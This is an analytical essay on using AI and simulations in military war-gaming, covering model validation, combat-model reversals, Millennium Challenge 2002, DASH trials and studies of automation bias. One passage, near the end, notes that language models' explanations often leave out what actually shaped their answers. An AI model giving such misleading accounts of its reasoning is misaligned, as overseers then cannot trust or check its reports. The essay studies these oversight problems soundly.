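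### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's general rules for checking simulations are in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which replaced a 2009 instruction. Verification means checking whether a program does what its designers specified. If they meant each launcher to fire twice and the code has it fire three times, verification should reveal the mistake. Validation means checking how accurately the model represents the real world for a particular use, for example whether simulated missiles hit as often as real ones do in tests. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for that use.

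The department requires all three for simulations that support its decisions, and the effort depends on how much is at stake. The record must list the version of the model, the intended use, the sources and dates of the data, and the known limitations. Accreditation for one use doesn't carry over to others. For example, a radar model may be good enough to compare two antennas but still predict poorly who would win a month-long campaign.

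Each service has the final say on how simulations represent its own forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how they represent foreign forces. This should make it harder for a service to improve its results by assuming a weak enemy.

The instruction defines a model as any physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. It doesn't mention AI, but the definition seems broad enough to cover a language model playing a Chinese admiral. If so, the Defense Intelligence Agency would have to decide whether the portrayal is valid, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle that. The decision would apply to only one version of the language model, so it could be out of date after an update.

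The manual for weapons tests is stricter and forbids testers to validate a model with the data they used to create, fit or train it. Few tests of a language model on past wars would meet this rule, because the model's training data probably includes how those wars ended. The manual also warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions.

These stricter rules cover simulations that stand in for live data in operational and live-fire tests, not war-games or planning tools in general. The manual requires uncertainty to be measured, while the general instruction describes measuring it as a useful supplement. An admiral could therefore receive a better-tested estimate of whether a missile will work than of whether a campaign plan will work.

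### What tests and past battles can check

Some parts of a simulation are easy to compare with reality. Testers can fire missiles at targets, measure a radar's range and time how long a crew takes to reload. If testers cannot test a model as a whole, the manual suggests validating its parts and the connections between them separately.

Past battles can test some of the rules for ground combat. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, compared daily losses in battles between 1943 and 2003. Average losses were 0.50 to 0.71 per cent of a force per day in cities and 0.76 to 1.27 per cent elsewhere. A simulation in which city fighting always causes higher daily losses than fighting elsewhere would conflict with this record. However, both ranges exclude Soviet attacks, and the second also excludes the Tet offensive in Vietnam, so an analyst would need to check whether those battles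 resemble the one in the simulation.

Many models also assume that a force gives up when its casualties reach a certain share of its strength, known as its breakpoint. *Decision in Battle* (Helmbold, 1971) compared this assumption with data from land battles. Decades later, the Dupuy Institute reported that C-WAM, a war-game model from the US Army's Center for Army Analysis, still used methods for casualties and breakpoints that could not reproduce real outcomes. A faster computer would run those methods more often but would not make them more accurate.

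Nobody can check a model of nuclear war against real events, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with mathematically optimal play, historical decisions and human players. These comparisons could expose odd behaviour, but none can establish what a particular leader would do. Real leaders don't always play optimally, a language model may have memorised the historical decisions, and human players are only substitutes for the leader.

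Evidence about ordinary strategic decisions is thin too. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Defense News that developers have not tested most widely used language models enough on strategy and statecraft. Kevin Mather of the GenWar Lab told the same outlet that AI can offer "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up learning but are "not the answer". His description is sensible for a discussion tool, but the percentages are not measurements of accuracy that planners can rely on.

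Nagy (2022), in *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, proposes that a program that recommends plans should learn first from professional war-games and then from live tests of equipment. Live tests would correct mistakes such as a wrong missile hit rate. War-games are weaker evidence because a program can learn to beat the officers playing the enemy and still lose to the real one.

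Nagy also warns that surprise is inevitable in war. For example, Azerbaijan's use of armed drones against Armenia in 2020 showed that a known technology can have an unexpected effect. A simulation could have represented every drone's range and warhead correctly and still failed to predict their combined effect.

### How more soldiers can lose a battle

Analysts who distrust a simulation's exact numbers may still trust it to show which option is better. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) points out that this requires the model to be monotonic, meaning that giving one side more combat power never makes that side's result worse. The article is the journal version of a 1991 RAND report of the same title, in which Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa showed that even a simple model could break this rule.

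*Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models* (Vinyard, 2001) sets out the rules of the RAND model. A small Blue force of strength *B* fights a larger Red force of strength *R*. In each time step, Blue loses *R*/2,048 soldiers and Red loses *B*/512, so each Blue soldier does four times as much damage as a Red one. Blue calls for 300 reinforcements when Red outnumbers it by at least four to one or when Blue falls below 80 per cent of its starting strength. The reinforcements arrive 70 steps later. Blue withdraws when Red outnumbers it ten to one or when Blue falls below 70 per cent of its starting strength. Red has similar rules with different ratios. Nothing in the model depends on chance.

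If Blue starts with 900 soldiers, the model behaves as expected, and Red wins if it starts with about 2,800 or more. But if Blue starts with 450, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's starting force grows from 700 to 1,800.

An invented battle with simpler numbers shows how this can happen. In it, 2,000 attackers face 500 defenders. The defenders lose two soldiers a minute, and the example leaves out the attackers' losses. The attackers outnumber the defenders four to one, so the defenders call for help immediately. Help arrives after 70 minutes, when 360 defenders are left. They would have withdrawn with fewer than 350 soldiers, so they hold the position.

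With 20 more soldiers, the defenders start with 520, and the attackers no longer outnumber them four to one. They therefore don't call for help until they are down to 500, ten minutes into the battle. Help would arrive at minute 80, but the defenders withdraw when they fall to 70 per cent of their starting strength, or 364 soldiers, which happens at about minute 78. They lose the battle because they started with more soldiers.

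In the RAND model, both sides have such rules, and each can call for reinforcements up to five times. A small change at the start can therefore shift the timing of everything that follows. Mathematicians call this extreme sensitivity to starting conditions "chaos."

Critics replied that the rules were unrealistic. Vinyard says that one critic, Cooper, let commanders count their reserves as well as the soldiers already fighting when deciding whether to withdraw, and the reversals disappeared. In the invented battle, the same change would make the 520 defenders wait for their reinforcements. This is good evidence that at least some reversals come from poor rules and not from the nature of war.

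However, analysts can repair a rule only after they notice the reversal. Vinyard examined 144 slices of the RAND model, varying two inputs in each, and found reversals in 78. Analysts also found reversals in Vector-in-Command, a much larger US Army model, and confirmed that its code and data were correct. A model that large has too many inputs for anyone to search every combination.

Adding randomness can reduce non-monotonicity. When Vinyard let the rates at which soldiers killed each other vary at random, the measured non-monotonicity fell by a factor of about 10,000 on average. But some choices of inputs to randomise made it about 100 times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, likewise found that where randomness was added, and how much, could change results substantially.

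This is especially dangerous when a program recommends one best plan. In the invented battle, the defenders hold with 500 or 510 soldiers but lose with 460 or 520. A recommendation of 500 would be correct in the simulation, but real units rarely arrive at exactly the planned strength. Analysts should also run the plan with slightly more and fewer soldiers, and with reinforcements that arrive early or late. If the winner keeps changing, the plan depends on timing that no commander can guarantee.

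### Millennium Challenge 2002

People can also override a simulation when they dislike the result. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week US exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ideas about fast, high-technology war. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) is an account of the exercise based on interviews with most of the senior officials and on the official report.

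Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, led the Red force, which most people took to represent Iraq or Iran. Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles launched from the ground, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper recalled that this took five or ten minutes.

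The exercise also included real troops, who were available to land only during a 36-hour window. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told the controllers to refloat the simulated ships. The controllers later forbade Red to fire on Blue's troop transports and told it to put its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command of Red six days into the exercise.

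Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), states that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they based the losses on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. In another case, Red asked to have terrorists shoot down one of Blue's transport aircraft. The controllers refused because the computer running Blue's deployment had too little spare memory to stop or change the schedule.

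The simulation had faults too. It did not let some of Blue's missiles shoot down air-launched missiles. When a retired naval officer corrected the damage estimate for this, Blue's losses fell by one ship. Other faults helped Blue, which fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than the Navy could have had, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

Correcting the estimate was good practice because the officer had found a specific fault and worked out its effect. The controllers had no such basis for their figure of four ships, which they chose so that the exercise could go on.

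Zenko cautions that most accounts give only Van Riper's side. Kernan had a reasonable case for refloating the fleet, because thousands of real troops were waiting to train. The Blue commander, B. B. Bell, called the defeat a great lesson and later set up at least 20 teams to challenge plans from the enemy's point of view. Senior officials made the more serious mistake when they said the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts, even though, according to the official report, "the end state was scripted".

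According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains government records, its researcher Nate Jones requested Van Riper's report in 2013. The group announced the report's release more than ten years later, in November 2024.

Fast simulation could reduce the pressure to override a result. If no real troops are waiting for the exercise to continue, analysts can save a battle in which the fleet sank and run another in which it survives. But they can also delete a battle with an embarrassing result and run a new one before anyone asks about it. A useful log would record the original result and each change to it, including who ordered the change and why.

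### What official reviews found

In 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote that the US military's ability to war-game had "atrophied", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. In response, the Pentagon set up a war-gaming fund, a group to coordinate games and a repository for information about them. Eight years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that serious problems remained.

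GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) reports that officials and contractors considered war-games vulnerable to bias, for example when a game is designed in a way that will probably produce a foregone conclusion. Staff may want to avoid embarrassing their leaders, and contractors may want to please a sponsor who could hire them again. One military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to promote systems it was selling. Another outside organisation knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to adjudicate the players' moves properly.

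Some results never left the organisation that ran the game, and others were never recorded. Most organisations did not have to add their games to the repository. Several officials had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed.

GAO found that Pentagon organisations had 10 separate frameworks for war-game quality, which shared 13 principles for designing, running and analysing games. But no single office oversaw all the department's war-gaming, and the services had no standard qualifications for the people who did it.

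GAO made 10 recommendations, and the department agreed with them. Three are now closed. The Navy and the Air Force have set standards for war-gaming staff, and the Space Force has set education requirements. The Navy has also created a two-week introductory course. According to GAO's tracker, the other seven are still open, and the department had provided no update on them as of December 2025. They include sharing data from games and assessing the risks of relying on outside providers.

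These gaps matter more as AI tools spread, because records of past games would help researchers compare AI players with human ones, and some records were never kept or shared. Officials also told GAO that they preferred government-developed software because they could see how it worked, and they advised caution with proprietary systems. The same advice applies to a commercial language model that plays the enemy.

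### Testing a plan against many assumptions

When analysts can't establish that one set of assumptions is right, they can run a plan under many sets and look for conditions in which it fails. Several participants in the argument over RAND's model recommended something similar in the 1990s. Analysts who do this are looking for a plan that does reasonably well across plausible conditions, even if another plan does better under their best guess.

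Suppose the defenders of the strait can fire their missiles at the first wave of ships or save them for the second. These invented figures show how often each plan wins.

| Assumptions | Fire at the first wave | Save for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 80% | 70% |
| Missiles hit 50 per cent of the time, not 70 | 48% | 62% |
| The first wave is mostly decoys | 45% | 65% |
| Both | 25% | 57% |

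Firing early wins more often under the best guess but does much worse if the guess is wrong. If the only doubt is about decoys, firing early gains 10 points when there are none and loses 20 when there are some, so it is the better choice only if the chance of decoys is below one in three. An intelligence officer may not know the exact chance but may well have evidence about whether it is above or below that.

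Machine speed is useful because the number of combinations of assumptions grows quickly. Ten uncertain assumptions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, and simulating each combination 100 times takes about 5.9 million runs. If each run covers a 30-day campaign, 100 computers working at 10,000 times real time, the speed the Air Force hopes for, would need almost six months.

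Analysts can get most of the benefit from far fewer runs. With Latin hypercube sampling, which Vinyard used to search the RAND model, they might divide the range of each assumption into 1,000 slices, take one value from each slice, and combine the values at random into 1,000 sets of assumptions. At 100 runs per set, the same 100 computers would finish in three days.

That is 100,000 runs, as many as it took to narrow the margin to 0.28 points at the start of this section. Spread over 1,000 combinations of assumptions, at 100 runs each, they leave a margin of about nine points on each combination. The analyst gets a less precise result for any one combination but learns roughly which ones the plan works under. Military Times reports that WarMatrix could run hundreds or thousands of iterations in the time it takes to play one tabletop game. The value of those iterations will depend largely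 on whether they test different assumptions or repeat the same ones.

A program can then look for what the defeats have in common. It might find that most occur when missiles hit less than 55 per cent of the time and the first wave contains decoys. Analysts should confirm the pattern with new simulation runs. A commander can understand it without reading through 100,000 battles, and can order a missile test or look for evidence of decoys.

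The same approach works for an AI enemy. Analysts can vary the model, its goals, and the framing and language of its briefing. League and Dawson cite research by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that language models gave answers more favourable to a government that tightly controls the press when prompted in that country's language. The research was not about strategy, but it gives analysts a reason to test a simulated Chinese leader in both English and Chinese. A plan that works against only one version may be exploiting a quirk of the model.

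This method still covers only the assumptions on the analysts' list, so it can't show the effect of anything the simulation leaves out, such as fuel. In 2002 an analyst could have tried a thousand different ranges for Red's missiles without testing a launch from a commercial ship. A sponsor can also protect a favourite plan by testing only a narrow range of values, such as missile hit rates between 65 and 75 per cent. Someone whose job is to defeat the plan should therefore help to choose the assumptions.

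## When people rely on the machine

Analysts can find out where a plan is likely to fail, but the commander still has to decide how far to rely on it. That decision matters because a plan can help or do harm only if someone acts on it.

### Following and refusing

Trust is the expectation that a tool will perform as it should, while reliance is acting on what it recommends. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) combines the two by defining trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Separating them is useful because an officer who doubts a tool may still follow it for lack of time. A questionnaire can measure that doubt, but researchers have to observe the officer's behaviour to see reliance.

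Calibrated trust means relying on a tool as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Suppose a tool that matches weapons to targets is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 40 per cent under cloud, while an officer working alone is right 70 per cent of the time in both. If 80 of 100 targets are in clear weather and 20 are under cloud, an officer who always follows the tool gets 84 right, and one who never does gets 70. An officer who follows it only in clear weather gets 90, but this requires knowing the tool's accuracy in each condition as well as its overall accuracy of 84 per cent.

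Now suppose a tool identifies an aircraft for the crew of an air-defence missile battery. Either kind of misplaced reliance can kill people.

| | The crew follows the advice | The crew refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool is right** | It says "airliner", and the airliner passes unharmed | It says "airliner", and the crew shoots the airliner down |
| **The tool is wrong** | It says "missile", and the crew shoots down a friendly jet | It says "missile", but the crew holds fire and the jet lands |

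Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine without checking it or despite conflicting evidence. People show algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, even when the machine is known to be more reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 as a case of over-reliance. Errors in the system's automatic identification and a habit of leaving it on automatic settings contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes as an example of the opposite error. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner before the crew shot it down. The overconfidence that Wood blames may still have played a part, because a crew can trust a system too much in general and still reject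 a crucial output.

A staff's mistake is harder to notice when it rejects a good plan from a machine than when it accepts a bad one. Nobody finds out that the rejected plan would have worked unless someone plays it out.

### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared people and planning tools in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six company teams and one military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a target. Crews then made that choice with and without the software.

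According to an official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the crews did alone. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds.

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave a more modest comparison in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, and the crew produced three in 16 minutes. That is only about three times as many, so the two accounts must cover different things, perhaps a single problem in one and a whole session in the other.

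Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with the crews'. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. For a tool that offers 300 options, that would cut the number of invalid ones from 90 to fewer than 30. General Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described one that called for a weapon with an infrared sensor but did not allow for cloud. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in proper checks, and he expected people to keep reviewing the plans for the foreseeable future.

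DASH 3 followed in September with American, Canadian and British players. The task was to produce whole courses of action, such as a way to protect a disabled ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

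Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several reasons for caution about this striking result from Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial. The Air Force deliberately gave the players unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not the space, cyber or naval side, and one had only two years' training. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

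The 97 per cent is also only the best tool's score. The Air Force's account leaves out the other tools' scores, who judged the plans and by what standard. DASH 3 also did not fully test the weakness General Claude had described. The simulation could not properly include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield, and a tool could cope with that and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

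The players trusted the tools more as the trial went on. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who was sceptical at first, called some of the plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them as starting points is sensible if the planner can tell what is missing. The Air Force did not report how often players corrected bad plans or made good ones worse, which would have helped show whether they could tell.

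### What people do with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance directly in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten more aircraft, partly hidden, for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

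People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

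The pattern is plausible, but a change of answer is not necessarily automation bias, because the count includes people who switched to the right answer. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than chance.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time the researchers separated right advice from wrong. After adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8 per cent of the rounds in which it was wrong, against 18 per cent for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was an AI or a person, as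 people with calibrated trust should. Military training may explain these results, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The figure probably overstates aversion. The cadets played 516 rounds, and the AI should have been right in about half of them. They kept their first answer in 229 of the rounds where it was right, or nearly nine in ten. But they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these rounds they had probably agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change.

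Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 military participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but explanations reduced this aversion. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a co-author's account of what appears to be the same work. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine, and more detailed information closed the gap.

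These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. They do not show that the participants were wrong to be cautious or that closing the gap was an improvement, since both depend on whether the machine was as reliable as the officers.

Advice does not always change people's decisions. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. An experiment with 81 people could have missed a small effect, but the researchers' explanation that the cadets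 trusted their own eyes is reasonable.

A planner who receives a simulated campaign can't check the result that way, because the battle has not happened. So over-reliance is a greater danger in war-gaming than these experiments suggest, unless the planner has another way to check.

### Under time pressure

Research on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines has produced mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit.

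The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number, but it didn't make them more frequent.

This matters for war-games because simulations also produce numbers, and people can give in to a number by degrees. Researchers measure the degree with the weight of advice,

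*W* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If an admiral expects to lose 12 ships, a simulation predicts four and the admiral settles on eight, *W* is (8 − 12) / (4 − 12), or 0.5. That is reasonable if the simulation is independent of the admiral's estimate and about as good. It is too much if the simulation has left out the enemy's submarines. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and time pressure increased it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

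The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked at a slower kind of decision. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered technology and regional experts to discuss an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They gave the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and predict the consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people at the table. The AI's advice became one more opinion to weigh, and the discussion suggested that the AI could slow a decision down.

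The participants in this workshop were not leaders, the assistant was hypothetical, and no real ships were at risk, so it offers limited evidence about how leaders behave, although some accounts use it that way. It does show which questions informed people think of when they have time to ask them. Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that time pressure could instead push a group to agree with the machine. An analyst might hesitate to contradict an AI, whose presence in the meeting one participant compared to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

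A fluent language model may make this worse. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that people who see such systems as increasingly human will credit them with judgement they lack and defer to them more. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding. But in Lushenko's 2023 survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, senior officers reported more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. The survey could not show whether they would insist on any of these conditions under time pressure.

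### Approving three hundred plans

Armed forces often require a person to approve each result because of worries about automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that people may let a machine think for them even when the evidence contradicts it. Approval can also fail when people don't have time to check the results properly.

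Suppose a planner has 20 minutes and a tool offers 300 options, as many as the two companies in DASH 2 produced for each problem. That leaves four seconds for each option, enough to read about 16 words. If a proper check of the weather, fuel and timing takes four minutes, the planner has time to check only five options. If the tool matches the best one in DASH 3, nine of the 300 options are bad. Five options picked at random would include a bad one only about 14 per cent of the time.

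A planner who approves all 300 without reading them will be right 97 per cent of the time, the same as a colleague who reads every word but catches no errors. Accurate tools can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Since a commander needs only one plan, the tool can rank the options and the staff can spend the whole 20 minutes on the top five. This is a much better use of the time, and it should catch a faulty plan among the five. But the tool's mistakes may also affect the ranking. For example, software that ignores cloud may fill the top of the list with options that use infrared weapons. The staff should therefore also check one or two lower-ranked options and a plan of its own.

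Ranking does not help when someone must check every result, as when an umpire must confirm 300 simulated engagements or an officer must approve a list of targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. One officer working an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each of the 50. If a careful review takes an hour, the headquarters needs seven officers. If it has only one, it can let the remaining targets wait or lower the standard of review.

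The organisation has more say than the officer in how far to rely on the machine. Early press reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If a commander sets that level too low, officers with no automation bias will still approve bad recommendations.

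A headquarters can test whether reviewers catch faulty plans by planting some. If staff put ten in a batch of 300 and the reviewer approves nine of them, that reviewer's approval is very weak evidence that a plan is sound. The test should also include some good plans that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything unusual.

The machine's speed can also give people more time instead of more options. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three staff officers described how their brigade used AI during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which left two-thirds of the available time for the units that had to carry them out. Those units could then look for mistakes in one order rather than choose among hundreds.

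### Who does the learning

Even a perfectly reliable tool could leave officers worse prepared. People learn from a war-game by making a plan, watching it fail and working out why. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 2)* quotes the war-gamer Yuna Wong's fear that "computers will do all the learning" and people will do none. It also describes a commander who thought an AI's advice might well be right but could not act on it without connecting it to personal experience. If machines play the games, fewer commanders will have that experience.

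Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry. Some philosophers regard moral judgement as a skill that fades without practice, so soldiers who leave hard choices to a machine may lose the ability to make them. They would then depend on the machine even where it had nothing useful to offer. Planning skills could fade in the same way. An officer who has spent five years choosing from a tool's options may have little idea how to begin a plan when the network fails.

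Faster games could let officers play more often. At GE 26, the Air Force's two-week game, players made a little over six moves. An officer who played a two-hour, six-move game against an AI every week for 50 weeks would make 300 moves in 100 hours, not much more than two ordinary working weeks, and nobody would have to bring 150 people together. Wargaming Weekly agrees that people can learn real lessons from an AI opponent.

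Whether the extra games help depends on what the officer does in them. Someone who writes 300 orders and sees each one tested gets more practice at planning than someone who picks from a menu 300 times. If the simulated enemy falls for the same feint every week, the officer may also come to rely on it and try it on a real enemy who isn't fooled. Colleges would therefore need to vary the opponent and sometimes use a human one.

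A staff college could measure how the tool affects learning by comparing two groups of students. One would write its own plan before seeing the tool's, and the other would start from the tool's plan and improve it. At the end of the year, both would plan an unfamiliar operation without the tool, against human opponents. The second group might well produce better plans all year and still do worse in the final game.

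## Must commanders act on what they do not understand?

A commander who rejects every plan that looks strange will sometimes reject the best one. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, argue that AI will make this mistake much more harmful. Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at Cyber Command. They begin with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. The Union general Ulysses S. Grant planned to leave his supply lines, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to produce plans that look to commanders the way Grant's looked to Sherman.

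### The argument

Hill and Blair's case rests on four claims:

- Advanced AI will find much better plans than people can.
- The more original a plan is, the harder it is for a commander to grasp.
- In war, nobody has time to check whether the AI's explanation of a plan is true.
- Rivals will use such plans.

Commanders must therefore act on plans they do not understand or risk defeat by an enemy who is willing to. Hill and Blair propose that commanders act when several independently built AIs agree, so that trust rests on this agreement rather than on explanations or blind faith.

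### Better plans outside the simulator

The evidence that AI will plan better than people comes from games. Hill and Blair cite AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, and AlphaStar. AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess, shogi and Go within hours, and AlphaStar played the video game StarCraft II in ways that top players found extremely unusual. Of these games, StarCraft is the most like war because players cannot see the whole map. But all three programs competed in the same game they had practised, whereas a military planning program practises in a simulation and its plan has to work in a real war.

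The military results in earlier sections share this limit. Chance and colleagues' program beat a human-written plan only in the simulation where it had trained, and nobody carried out the plans from the Air Force's DASH 3 trial in the field.

AI may eventually plan campaigns better than any staff, but a commander will still have to judge each plan individually. If a tool's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and the staff's succeed 60 per cent, three in ten of the tool's plans still fail, and the commander needs some way to recognise them.

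### Strange plans, good and bad

Hill and Blair's example of a good move that people could not understand is AlphaGo's move 37, but AlphaGo's losing moves two games later also looked strange. Suppose a search produces 100 plans, of which 10 are brilliant, 20 win only because of a fault in the simulator, and 70 are ordinary. If the brilliant and the faulty plans all look strange and the ordinary ones do not, a commander who followed every strange plan would be right only a third of the time.

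An original plan can still be easy to understand. Sherman understood what Grant meant to do but disagreed with him about the risk, saying that an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get Grant into such a position. Staff officers can argue about that kind of risk, for example by asking whether the army could feed itself on the march.

A plan can also be hard to find but easy to understand. A program might need thousands of simulated battles to discover the feint described earlier, but the feint works for a simple reason: the enemy sends its reserve to any sector where it detects more than ten ships.

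Hill and Blair's claim fits best when a plan has no central idea and wins through hundreds of small adjustments to the timing and position of many units. An officer might never see why it works. But such a plan may fail if just a few units arrive late, and the staff can test for this in the simulation.

### Testing a plan nobody can explain

Hill and Blair compare an AI's explanation to the story parents tell about Santa Claus, which accounts for the presents and satisfies the child but is false. Experiments on language models partly support this comparison, since the models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers.

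However, people can test whether something works without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. A staff can run an unexplained plan in a second simulator, vary the assumptions, ask an experienced officer to defeat it, and have a real battalion attempt its hardest step. But doctors had millions of patients to learn from, and a campaign happens only once, so the staff can test parts of the plan in the field but has to rely on simulation for the whole.

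The commander can also ask the tool to predict what should happen at each stage. If it predicts that the enemy's reserve will move north by the third day and the reserve does not move, the commander can stop the operation. A plan that can be stopped partway requires much less trust than one that cannot be reversed after the first hour.

All of this takes time that Hill and Blair think commanders will not have. They cite the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan workshop as evidence that leaders slow down to question an AI, although no leaders took part. Most documented uses of AI in war-gaming allow much more time than a crisis would. GE 26, for example, concerned future forces, and a staff planning years ahead has time to examine a surprising result.

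The claim about time is much stronger for air defence crews, who may have only minutes. A headquarters whose prepared plan has just failed is somewhere in between, because it may have a few hours. That could be enough to test a plan in a fast simulation under different assumptions before anyone has to approve it.

A rival also has to sort good plans from bad ones. In the example of the 100 plans, an enemy who followed every strange plan would usually be acting on a fault in its own simulator. The side that tests its plans better has the advantage, and it is not necessarily the side that asks fewer questions.

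### Sherman's trust in Grant

Hill and Blair conclude from Vicksburg that trust comes from results. Sherman had fought under Grant at Shiloh a year earlier and knew what Grant could do. An AI would need its own record, and statistics can give a rough estimate of how long it would have to be.

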